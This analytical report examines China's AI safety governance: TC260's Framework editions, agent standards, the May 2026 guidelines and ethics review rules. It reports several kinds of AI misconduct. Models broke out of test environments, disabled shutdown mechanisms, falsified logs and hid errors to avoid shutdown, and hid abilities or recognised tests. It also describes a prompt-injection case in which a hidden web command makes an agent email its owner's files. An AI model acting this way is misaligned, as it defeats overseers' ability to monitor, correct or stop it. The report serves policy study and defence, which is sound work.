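The preface to the third edition contains a warning with no equivalent in the first. TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models and algorithms learn and optimise by themselves and recursively improve. Recursive improvement means that an AI system helps to make a better one, which can then help more in making the next. Because of this trend, the committee asks whether people will be able to keep up.

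Self-replication, which TC260 mentioned in 2024, is a different danger from recursive improvement. A system that copies itself may be harder to switch off, but the copies are no more capable than the original. Recursive improvement could make each generation more capable than the last and leave people less time to understand it. It would also explain the leaps that the second edition warns about without giving a cause, although TC260 does not make that connection.

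Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites the passage as evidence that Beijing recognises the danger. She argues that the United States and China should slow their race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly. TC260 makes a milder request in the preface, for "attention and vigilance". A few lines later, in the general principles, it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". A government could take the warning seriously and still want its companies to automate AI research as fast as they can, particularly if it expects foreign companies to do the same.

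Those general principles also call for studying shared norms (共识性准则, "norms based on consensus") for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The first edition had no similar call. The verb is "study", so the committee is asking for work towards an agreement and has not proposed any terms.

### Weapons knowledge

TC260 warned in 2024 that AI could greatly reduce the expertise people need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It asked developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training sets, remove features that could be abused and get better at tracing what customers use their systems for. TC260 listed this risk together with cyber weapons under "dual-use" technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses.

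In a passage that Jiang quotes, the second edition says the danger starts with training, because developers use broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about such weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while preparing an answer. The framework warns that extremists or terrorists could use the two together to acquire know-how and eventually make weapons, which would weaken existing arms control systems. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge in training.

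TC260 headed this entry "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons. Here, people lose control of the knowledge, though the AI may be working exactly as its user intends. The Framework therefore uses "loss of control" for two quite different problems, this one and losing control of the AI itself.

One remedy in the 2025 edition was to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, which TC260 carried over almost word for word from the first edition. This would help limit what a model memorises, but it does little about retrieval, because a model can look up a document that its developer left out of the training data. Developers would also need to control which sources a model can search and which questions it will answer. Filtering has a drawback too, because much of the biology that would help a weapons maker is also useful to vaccine developers.

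### Agents that attack networks

In the first edition, TC260 treated AI as a tool that people use in cyberattacks. It listed finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code and sending phishing emails, and noted that AI made attacks easier to carry out and harder to stop. The countermeasure it matched to this risk was a mechanism to prevent outsiders from tampering with a model. This would not stop an attacker who uses a model without tampering with it.

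By 2026 TC260 thought that AI threatened to reshape the balance between cyber attack and defence, and the third edition of its framework splits this risk into three entries. First, the ability to attack is spreading because people can now order a complex attack in ordinary language. Second, defences are falling behind because many rely on fixed rules and known samples of malicious code, and AI can change tactics to get past them. Third, uneven progress in AI upsets the balance of cyber power, by which the committee probably means the balance between countries as well as companies.

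In the last of the three entries, TC260 describes an agent with a legitimate goal that oversteps the rules, forms the intention to attack and carries out the attack by itself. The committee writes that in serious cases this could cause a widespread incident without warning. A safeguard against malicious requests would miss it, because the user's request was innocent.

A second box explains how this could happen. Models have become better at reasoning about code and planning long tasks, and developers give agents access to networks and files and let them run programs. If the limits on a model's behaviour, its isolation from other systems and the monitoring of its actions are all inadequate, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations. TC260 reports that in research and testing, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, broken through the limits of their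 test environments and connected to outside networks.

The two meanings of *anquan*, safety and security, come closest together in this entry. The cause is a safety failure because nobody meant any harm, but network defenders have to deal with the consequences as a security incident, whoever or whatever began it. The day before the third edition came out, Chen Yixin, the security minister, had warned about foreign models as weapons against China. TC260's entry applies equally to a Chinese company's own agent working for a Chinese customer.

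### Open-weight models

TC260's treatment of open models has changed more than its treatment of weapons. In the first edition (2024), TC260 warned that security flaws in a general-purpose foundation model could pass to the models built on it, but it did not single out open-weight models. It mentioned releasing technology as open source only as a way to help protect China's supply chain from foreign restrictions.

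A year later TC260 added that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this edition the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. They found the proposed countermeasure "unsatisfying" because it only called for stronger assessment of flaws that spread from one model to another. Such an assessment can find defects that a developer left in by accident, but it cannot stop a criminal from retraining a sound model for a bad purpose.

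In the third edition, TC260 says more directly that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. The same entry also criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them. TC260 does not say which kind is safer. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers also argue for openness on the grounds that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify open-weight models and use them for defence.

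The third edition apparently goes further in restricting users. In a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said that TC260 had specified prohibited conduct and drawn "red lines" for downloading and using open models. The guest, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, replied that safety requirements should be proportionate to the risk. A red line in an advisory document carries no penalty of its own, and it would be particularly hard to apply to someone running a downloaded model on a private computer.

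### Grading a risk

TC260 introduced risk grading in 2025 to help regulators decide how strictly to treat a particular system. The grade depends on the AI's application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. SESEC gives the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The committee kept the three factors in 2026 and said that countermeasures should match the grade.

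Sheehan and Singer describe the system as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it, so any worked example is approximate. For example, a company that runs a city's electricity network might use a model to answer customers' questions about their bills. The scenario is fairly harmless, and the model only answers questions. The scale may be large, with a million customers, but a wrong answer would cause each of them little more trouble than a phone call. An energy regulator would probably grade the risk as low or moderate.

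Now suppose the company turns the same model into an agent that can open and close switches on the network. The scenario is now critical infrastructure, the system plans and acts for itself, and one mistake could cut off power to the whole city. All three factors raise the risk, so "major" or "extremely serious" would be a reasonable grade. If an engineer had to approve each action, the regulator might give the same model a lower grade, because the agent could no longer act alone.

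This works well for ordinary regulation, because the billing assistant isn't subject to the controls that the switching agent needs. It works less well for dangers that exist before anyone has chosen an application. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, the scenarios and scale of its use are unknown and may stay unknown. If the model already has the knowledge to help someone make a pathogen, a grade that depends on scenario and scale comes too late. Only the model's level of intelligence can be judged at that point, and even that judgement could be wrong if the model hides its abilities.

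In the first edition, TC260 had also proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a threshold, as well as those used in particular industries. It wanted these systems to have safety protection from design through maintenance. Such a threshold can apply to a model before it has any users, which makes it better suited to catastrophic risks, but the committee did not say where to set it.

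### What the drafters ask of developers

Much of the advice to developers is standard engineering practice. In the first edition, TC260 asked them to check their data, test models regularly in isolated environments, write detailed test reports and be able to roll a commercial product back to an earlier version. It also asked for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to keep value and ethical risks controllable. It asked companies offering AI services to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities, and users in key sectors to be ready to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

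In 2025, TC260 reorganised this advice by stage of a system's life, from research to use. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures, including checks on third-party tools before deployment and logging during operation. For loss of control, the committee suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations. An appendix on trustworthy AI, which also covers value alignment, puts human control first and says humans should keep the final decision at critical stages.

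A stop button is a sensible precaution against a malfunctioning system, but it works only if the system cannot disable it. A year later, TC260 reported models that had disabled their shutdown mechanism. Developers could put the switch somewhere the model cannot reach, such as in the hardware or in a separate system that cuts off computing power. Keeping a capable agent away from such controls is partly ordinary computer security, which may be one reason TC260, a cybersecurity committee, considers the problem manageable.

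Testing has a similar difficulty. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that evaluation combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Tests should also change as the technology does. Having several layers of testing helps if one tester is careless or has something to hide, but it helps less if the model recognises tests in general and behaves well in all of them.

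In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, admitted that some of the testing was not yet in place. He said China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors (hidden ways in) in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. Guardrails protect users from much of the harm described in the Framework. His comments came in the week that TC260 published an edition of the Framework promoted as more practical than earlier ones.

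The third edition's largest addition on agents is an appendix, the "Agentic AI risk management framework". It runs to nine pages in Chinese, against three for the grading principles and two for trustworthy AI. The risks it addresses follow from how agents work. In the main text, TC260 lists four kinds:

- Someone may steal an agent's credentials, or its owner may give it more permissions than it needs.
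- The agent may misunderstand its goal while planning, or an attacker may replace the goal.
- The tools and services it calls may be compromised and send it false data.
- Its memory may be wrong, or an attacker may alter or steal what it has stored.

All four can involve attackers, but two can also happen without one, through bad planning or faulty memory. An agent with too many permissions can do more damage, so limiting permissions is useful with or without an attacker. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng explains the new attention to agents by saying that earlier technology carried information from the real world into computer networks, whereas agents' actions on the network now affect the real world. TC260 addresses a related concern in four separate entries on robots and other "embodied" AI, including one on groups of machines in which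 a single failure spreads to the rest.

### Who wrote it

All three editions carry TC260's name, but many organisations helped write them. According to the CAC's announcement of the second edition, as translated by Geopolitechs, the national computer emergency response centre organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to draft it. For the third, according to the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, along with research institutes and companies. Li and Wang, who explained the new edition on television, work for the academy and the support centre.

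The CAC's own technical staff were involved, so the regulator probably knew about the warnings, but that doesn't mean they are the leadership's considered view. A drafting group of this size can accept an entry because a few members care about it and nobody else objects. That may explain why the list includes self-aware machines, mislabelled training data and complaints about export controls without ranking them by importance.

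Companies in the group have a stake in what the framework recommends. Alibaba, which the second edition lists in its acknowledgments, publishes open-weight models and would lose from strict limits on them. This could partly explain why that edition's countermeasure on open models is weak. But no public record shows who drafted which line, and it is equally likely that the drafters had no good technical remedy to propose, since nobody elsewhere has found a reliable way to control a model after publishing it.

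The committee's background in cybersecurity has probably also shaped the text. The third edition is most concrete on permissions, isolation and intrusions, which cybersecurity specialists know well, and much vaguer in its call for catastrophic-risk norms. The level of detail in an entry may therefore reflect the drafters' expertise as much as the government's fears.

### How far the Framework previews regulation

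Sheehan and Singer read the second edition as a preview of technical standards and possibly of regulation. They compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, another voluntary guide that others can turn into rules, and expect China to do this much faster. They point partly to how quickly standards followed the first edition. They also think standards and model evaluations suit the Party's aims, because these can change quickly and companies can help write them. Using them, China could reduce the dangers without heavy new laws that might slow its industry.

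They judge that China lags behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks. They think the second edition added technical work that might give substance to safety language that had been mostly symbolic. They also observe that a system beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control. If so, the Party has its own reason to take the danger seriously, even if it doesn't share the outlook of Western safety researchers.

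The prediction is more persuasive for labels on AI-generated content, which are easy to specify and check, than for deceptive models. A standard on deceptive models would need a test that such models cannot recognise, and no country has yet produced one. So even a government that wanted to turn every warning into a standard would be late to set one for deception.

The Framework remains advice, and DataGuidance's *China* notes that the first edition was not even a national standard. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, says that regulators can use the third edition as a "ruler" when they supervise companies, but he gives no case in which one has.

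Catastrophic risks also take up little of the list. Of the first edition's 26 entries, one is about AI becoming uncontrollable, one about weapons and one about cyberattacks. Most of the others deal with familiar problems such as bias, false output, data leaks and fake content. In the third edition, the group of inherent risks alone has 17 entries, including seven about data and one about models that deceive their evaluators. Counting entries is a crude measure, because some matter much more than others, and TC260 gave the deceptive models a box with examples. But a compliance officer working through the third edition would spend far more time on the sources, labelling and leakage of data than on whether a model might resist being switched off.

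## How standards and guidelines turn warnings into instructions

The Framework warns that an agent might resist being switched off, but it doesn't specify what kind of switch to build, who should be able to use it or whom to call afterwards. TC260 puts such details in standards and practice guides. Most of these are advisory too, but they are specific enough for an inspector, a customer or a judge to compare with what a company has done.

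### From research report to standard

A standard may begin with a research report. In the preface to a 2026 report on industrial robots, TC260's secretariat says that these reports review the technology, industry and existing standards, describe the risks, and recommend what to standardise. Working groups then discuss proposals, and TC260 publishes its priorities for the year. A drafting group writes the text, the public comments on it, and the Standardization Administration of China issues the final version as a national standard.

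The recommended standard on generative AI services took about fourteen months to go from a technical document to a national standard. Its drafters worked from a document that TC260 had published in February 2024, according to a translator's note in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) reported that TC260 released a draft in May and took comments until 22 July. The final text came out in April 2025.

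Practice guides can be issued faster. The secretariat publishes them itself and, in the preface to a draft guide on AI applications, describes them as practical guidance on laws, standards and topical incidents. In July 2026 it allowed two weeks for comments on drafts about AI browsers and how agents interact, according to *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026) by USITO, an American technology trade group.

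A guide or recommended standard gains force when someone with power over a company relies on it. The CAC uses the generative AI standard this way when it decides which chatbots may launch, and it is preparing to do something similar with home security cameras. In November 2025 it proposed a cybersecurity label for internet-connected products, and in March 2026 TC260's secretariat drafted a practice guide containing the tests for cameras, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). The guide has no legal force of its own, but a manufacturer that wants the label will have to pass its tests.

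Customers can also make a guide binding. The drafters of the guide on AI applications include two large state banks, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China, alongside suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. If a bank writes the guide into a purchase contract, the supplier is contractually obliged to follow it. A claimant could also use a published standard to argue that a developer did too little to prevent harm, since the Supreme People's Court has told judges to consider what developers did to prevent it.

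Companies may not follow these standards and guidelines in full. CSET doubts that the state can enforce the stricter parts of the generative AI standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### An emergency plan for AI services

The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI among the risks officials should monitor. Seven months later, TC260 published a practice guide on what companies should do when a generative AI service goes wrong. TC260 had released a draft in December 2024, three months after the first edition of the Framework, and allowed two weeks for comments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security* (2024).

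Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* groups the incidents in the guide into three types:

- Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output, including advice on hacking or stealing data.
- Data incidents include leaks, tampering and the "poisoning" of training data with false or malicious material.
- Cyberattacks include tampering with a model and flooding a service with traffic until it fails.

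Companies assign each incident one of four grades, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the loss to the business and the harm to society. The lowest grade is "general". A mass leak of sensitive personal data, for example, would be "major", the second-highest grade, and large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be "especially major", the highest.

Suppose a health chatbot starts revealing patients' records. Its provider should already have formed a response team, held drills, and set up automated alerts on the model's inputs and outputs. Staff would classify the leak as a data incident, probably grade it as major, and activate their response plan. They might suspend the service or retrain the model, and they would report to the regulator. Afterwards they would audit the incident and update their procedures.

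The regulator would depend heavily on the company's own report to learn of the leak. Concordia AI describes reporting significant incidents as a requirement, but a practice guide cannot create a penalty, so any punishment for not reporting would have to come from a law or regulation.

Almost all of this concerns ordinary failures. Concordia AI found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control or other dangerous misuse, such as help with weapons. It expects the guide to be useful against such dangers later, because companies will already have response teams and channels to the authorities. That seems right for a dangerous model on the provider's servers, where staff can suspend the service. The guide would help much less with an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

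The grading system also has no criterion for near misses. All three criteria measure importance or damage, so a model's failed attempt to break out of its test environment might receive the lowest grade, or none. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because the next one may be a crash, and a near miss with an advanced model could be just as informative.

### The OpenClaw warnings

AI agents gave Chinese authorities a more urgent reason to write instructions. In early 2026 many people in China began using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a computer and lets it run commands, open files and control a browser. AIIA, an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT, reports that Chinese cloud companies offered one-click installation and that organizations in finance, manufacturing and government were running trials (AIIA, 2026).

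Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* traces the official response. On 5 February MIIT warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, warned more specifically that an agent might misunderstand its user, install a malicious plug-in or follow instructions that someone had hidden in a web page (a "prompt injection"). For example, an agent sent to compare hotel prices could obey a hidden command to email its owner's files to a stranger.

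A week later the Ministry of State Security warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation, in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" whose title plays on the claw in the software's name. The title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. CNCERT then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a practice guide covering the software from installation to removal.

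TC260 released a guide on deploying and using agents on 1 July. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, it is meant to help individuals and organisations assess, run and retire agents securely. It therefore leaves much of the work to the people who install an agent, who may know far less about its weaknesses than its developers do. AIIA's guide is for providers as well as users, and includes a checklist for inspecting themselves. Checking cloud companies is more practical, because a single change to a one-click installation can protect thousands of customers who would never read a guide. AIIA has been testing these companies' platforms.

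### Eleven threats and eight standards

TC260's secretariat also released five research reports at a conference in Zhuhai, including one on agents, as SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) shows. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the 90-page report on agents divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, identifies 11 threats across these four areas and lists countermeasures for each threat.

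Most of the threats are operational, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that cascade between systems. The countermeasures also include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI interprets these as showing some concern about loss of human control. They would be sensible even without that concern, since a company also needs to be able to stop an agent that is deleting the wrong files.

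The secretariat proposed eight new standards and gave six of them priority for the next one or two years. These six include standards for testing agents, securing connections and cooperation between them, and classifying their applications by risk. A basic security framework comes first on the list. Companies do not have to follow a research report, but a developer could use this one to predict what testers will soon ask about.

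Research usually comes before drafting, but that order was no longer being followed by the time the report appeared. At the same conference, TC260's members were discussing a CAC proposal for a mandatory standard on agents.

### The guidelines of May 2026

On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC and MIIT issued their joint opinions on agents, often called guidelines in English. A commentary in Huanqiu, *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* (2026), attributed the timing partly to the spread of OpenClaw, which had shown that instructions could induce an agent to launch cyberattacks. The agencies also had a growth target in mind. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cited the State Council's target of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027.

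The official said three dangers had made the guidelines necessary: leaks of private information, actions beyond an agent's authority and "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控). The guidelines list a similar phrase, which The Straits Times translates as "operational loss of control", alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. In that context, it most naturally means an agent malfunctioning in use, although it could also cover something worse.

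In the guidelines, the agencies call for security tools that would improve the ability to notice when an agent misbehaves, step in, stop it and put things right afterwards. The Reuters story in the same newspaper is too strong in describing this as an obligation on developers. In the bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the clause is in a section on building the industry's technical foundations, and the Chinese sentence does not name who must develop the tools. A developer would be wise to build them, but could not breach this clause by failing to.

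The agencies are more specific about which decisions an agent may make. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates their call to distinguish three kinds of decision: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users must keep the right to know about the decisions an agent makes alone, and the final say over them. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026), treats this division as a key regulatory development for companies.

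The guidelines leave others to decide which actions an agent may take alone, which need approval and which only people should take. The maker of an office agent might let it sort email by itself, require approval before it writes to a customer and leave signing contracts to people. Payments are harder to classify because if the agent pays a bill alone, the user's final say comes after the money has gone. The company would need to have the agent ask for approval first or make the payment reversible.

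Checks depend on the sector. In sensitive fields, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide where agents may be used and to apply filing, testing and product recalls in line with existing law. Companies offering agents for entertainment or office work would mostly assess themselves. Because opinions cannot create new licences, regulators will need a higher-ranking text to require any filing. Recalls work better for agents that a company runs for its customers than for OpenClaw, which people can run on their own machines.

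Geopolitechs observes that catastrophic risk is not central to the document, and attributes this to a view among many Chinese experts that stories of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. In practice, these experts argue, people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and shut it down. The argument is reasonable as long as those limits hold. But in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a test environment built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. A month later, TC260 itself wrote about models that had interfered with their shutdown mechanisms.

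### A working group for AI

TC260 announced a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Previously, one group had covered AI along with quantum computing and other new technologies. Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs WG9, and the vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre for security evaluation. SESEC counted 89 member organisations in April, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. Concordia AI, the source of much of the English-language reporting on TC260, is also a member.

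At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Four days later TC260 published its AI priorities for the year:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of organisations' AI security capabilities
- AI services that imitate human companionship
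- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

Loss of control is missing from the list, although TC260 had planned standards on it in its January 2025 draft blueprint. That draft mapped 24 current and future standards. According to Concordia AI, it also covered alignment and proposed a guide to building guardrails to address loss of control. The guardrails item on the 2026 list may derive from that guide, but it is hard to tell from the title alone, because "guardrails" can also mean a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting its users. When WG9 began work, TC260 had not updated the blueprint to match the second edition of the Framework.

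The priorities place no obligations on companies until standards follow. The CAC's proposed mandatory standard, one of the projects before WG9, could change that. It would cover agents on phones, computers, wearable devices and in the cloud, and would apply to manufacturers, developers and operators. SESEC reports that the standard includes limits on permissions and tools, human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs, continuous monitoring, blocking of abnormal behaviour and emergency shutdown.

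Some participants objected that nobody had clearly defined an agent, that the technology was immature and that early rules could hold back innovation. On 27 June, the Standardization Administration of China still put the standard first on a list of 29 mandatory projects. Most of the others cover products such as woodworking machines, farm equipment and wheelchairs. The administration's notice, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), names China Mobile, a state electronics standards institute and CNCERT as drafters. It sets an 18-month schedule, the longest on the list, so the standard is due around the end of 2027. Once it takes effect, companies may not sell agents that fail it.

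### Whether the same controls would stop a dangerous system

These texts deal mainly with data leaks and misused tools, judging by Concordia AI's descriptions of the emergency guide and the agent report, and Geopolitechs' reading of the May guidelines. But a company needs many of the same controls whatever has gone wrong. If an agent sent to fix a software fault starts probing other computers on the network, limited permissions will restrict the damage and an alarm will alert the staff. They can then shut the agent down without first knowing whether it misunderstood its task, obeyed a hidden command or was pursuing a goal of its own.

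This reply is persuasive for agents that run on a company's own systems and do not try to evade its controls, but weaker for agents that do try. Chinese researchers have found signs of such evasion. In a paper summarised by Concordia AI, a team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models as agents in dilemmas where they could finish a task only by acting maliciously. Eight misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. Under an apparent threat of shutdown, some agents falsified logs and hid errors to keep operating. The proposed mandatory standard includes both logs and shutdown, and an agent of this kind could falsify its logs to avoid being shut down.

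The reply does not work for weapons. Someone who asks a model for help in making a pathogen needs only an answer, which an agent can give without exceeding its permissions or behaving abnormally. Preventing that depends on what information the model contains and which requests it refuses, and a shutdown button changes neither. The proposed standard covers agent applications in use on devices or in the cloud, so it also seems to leave out a developer's experiments with a model before release, when possibly nobody else knows what the model can do.

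China Mobile is leading the drafting of the mandatory standard, so the drafters should have easy access to its researchers' findings. The drafters could require companies to keep logs where an agent cannot alter them, and to test the shutdown mechanism on an agent that has a reason to avoid being shut down.

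## What the binding rules require today

Companies will not have to follow the mandatory standard on agents until around the end of 2027. For now, their legal duties on AI come mainly from five broader texts, alongside narrower ones such as the 2026 rule on AI companions. None of the five contains a specific rule on biological weapons or on AI that escapes human control.

| Text | Issuer and form | In force | Whom it binds | Penalties |
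|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | CAC and six other bodies; departmental rule | 15 August 2023 | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Mostly from other laws |
| Labelling measures | CAC and three other bodies; joint notice, with a mandatory standard | September 2025 | Providers of generated content, platforms and users | From other laws |
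| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress; law | January 2026 | The state | None for developers |
| AI ethics review measures | MIIT and nine other bodies; joint notice | On issue, spring 2026 | Institutions whose AI work may raise ethical risks | From other laws |
| Opinion on AI disputes | Supreme People's Court; judicial policy document | 7 September 2026 | No one directly; it guides judges | None of its own |

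### Filing a generative AI service

The interim measures on generative AI apply to companies that run a chatbot themselves and to those that let other firms build a model into their products through a programming interface. Only services that could sway public opinion have to file. White & Case quotes the wording as "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization".

A general chatbot will almost always meet this test, since it can talk to millions of people about anything. An assistant that helps chemists plan experiments could be more dangerous, but its provider could reasonably argue that it doesn't influence public opinion, so they don't need to file.

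Providers also have continuing duties, whether or not they must file. They must use lawfully sourced training data and base models, give data annotators clear rules, and handle complaints from the public. When illegal content appears, they must remove it promptly, retrain the model to prevent a repeat, and report it to the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can take technical measures against it, such as blocking.

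Regulators can inspect providers but rely mostly on other laws to punish them. White & Case gives the example of the Personal Information Protection Law, under which a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan and may have to cease business. The police have punished at least one AI company for handling sensitive personal information without first assessing the impact, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a monthly bulletin on AI law from the law firm Merits & Tree. None of the five texts sets a comparable fine for launching a model that can provide dangerous information about pathogens.

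### Labels and the Cybersecurity Law

The labelling measures came into force in September 2025. The CAC issued them with MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. Providers must add a visible or audible label to generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and mark posts accordingly, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. The labels help people recognise a faked video of an official, but they don't prevent a model from giving an accurate answer to a dangerous question.

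Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, the AI clause of 2025, ranks highest among the five texts and requires the least of companies. It assigns duties only to the state, including helping to supply data and computing power and monitoring risks. Concordia AI points out that the legislature placed the article in the law's chapter on support and promotion, and that the article does not directly address any specific risk, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

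The clause may still be useful to officials who write later rules. A ministry that wanted developers to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour could now cite Article 20 as its legal basis, though it is uncertain whether such a general sentence would be enough.

### Ethics review before a project starts

Of the five texts, only the ethics review measures, published on 2 April 2026, require institutions to examine the dangers of an AI project before a product exists. They cover research, development and other AI activities in China that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies must have their own projects reviewed. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates science ethics overall, and MIIT leads on AI, as SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations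 on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* explains.

However, they probably rank below the generative AI measures. The ten bodies issued them as a numbered joint notice, not as an order signed by a minister, which suggests a normative document rather than a departmental rule. Xinhua's official English report, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), calls them a "trial guideline". In keeping with the limits on normative documents, Article 32 refers officials to four laws for any punishment: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. To punish a company for skipping a review, an agency would therefore have to find both the breach and the penalty in a higher-ranking text. The most likely source is the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, since the drafters cite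 it first as their legal basis.

#### Committees and outside centres

Article 9 calls for institutions that work on AI to set up ethics committees in line with Article 4 of the general rules on science ethics, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), which makes a committee compulsory only for institutions whose research touches ethically sensitive areas. Concordia AI notes that the draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", and that the final version drops those words. An institution that has no committee, or whose committee is not capable of reviewing the project, must send it to an outside service centre. Every project within the scope therefore needs a review, but some AI companies could probably do without a committee of their own.

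Local governments and ministries may set up these service centres within existing organisations, and supervise them. A centre can carry out a project's first review or its extra expert round, but not both. CAICT, MIIT's think tank, has signalled that it may set up a centre. It also plans to work with a state electronics standards institute on supporting standards for topics such as risk assessment and the skills reviewers need.

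In May, MIIT began testing the ethics review system in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The report names algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as growing ethical risks, so the first reviewers will probably spend more time on hiring software and companion apps than on pathogen risks.

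#### What reviewers look at

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains a full translation of the measures. The head of a project applies for ethics review with a plan covering the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses. The application must also include an assessment of ethical risks, with plans for monitoring and emergencies. At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and they should together cover AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. If the risks are no greater than those of daily life, two members can review the project under a simplified procedure.

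Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Under controllability, they ask whether the system will hold up in extreme conditions, whether users can direct it and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developers have prepared for emergencies. This is close to the concern about loss of control in TC260's Framework, but the question about control concerns users and ordinary operation. The measures contain no test for a model that hides its abilities and no threshold above which a project must stop.

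The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. A project sent back for changes must be reviewed again (修改后再审), as MIIT's official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), confirms. Geopolitechs mistranslates this option as "approval after modification". An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee. In most cases, approved projects are checked again at least once a year, and the committee can suspend or end them if the risks have changed.

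#### The extra round of expert review

Some projects need a second review after the committee has approved them. A provincial authority or a ministry organises a panel of outside experts, which has 30 days to give its opinion. The list of projects that trigger this has three entries:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or guide social consciousness
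- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health

The list therefore covers highly autonomous systems only if developers build them for risky settings. It would include an AI system that chooses drug doses in a hospital or runs a chemical plant by itself. A general-purpose agent that can work alone for days on any computer task might not be covered, because its developer did not design it for a dangerous setting. The Chinese wording can be read more broadly, since *anquan* could include security as well as safety and the phrase ends with "and so on" (等). On a broad reading, an official could include an agent with access to a bank's network, but would find it much harder to include a model that can only explain how to culture a pathogen, because that model makes no decisions.

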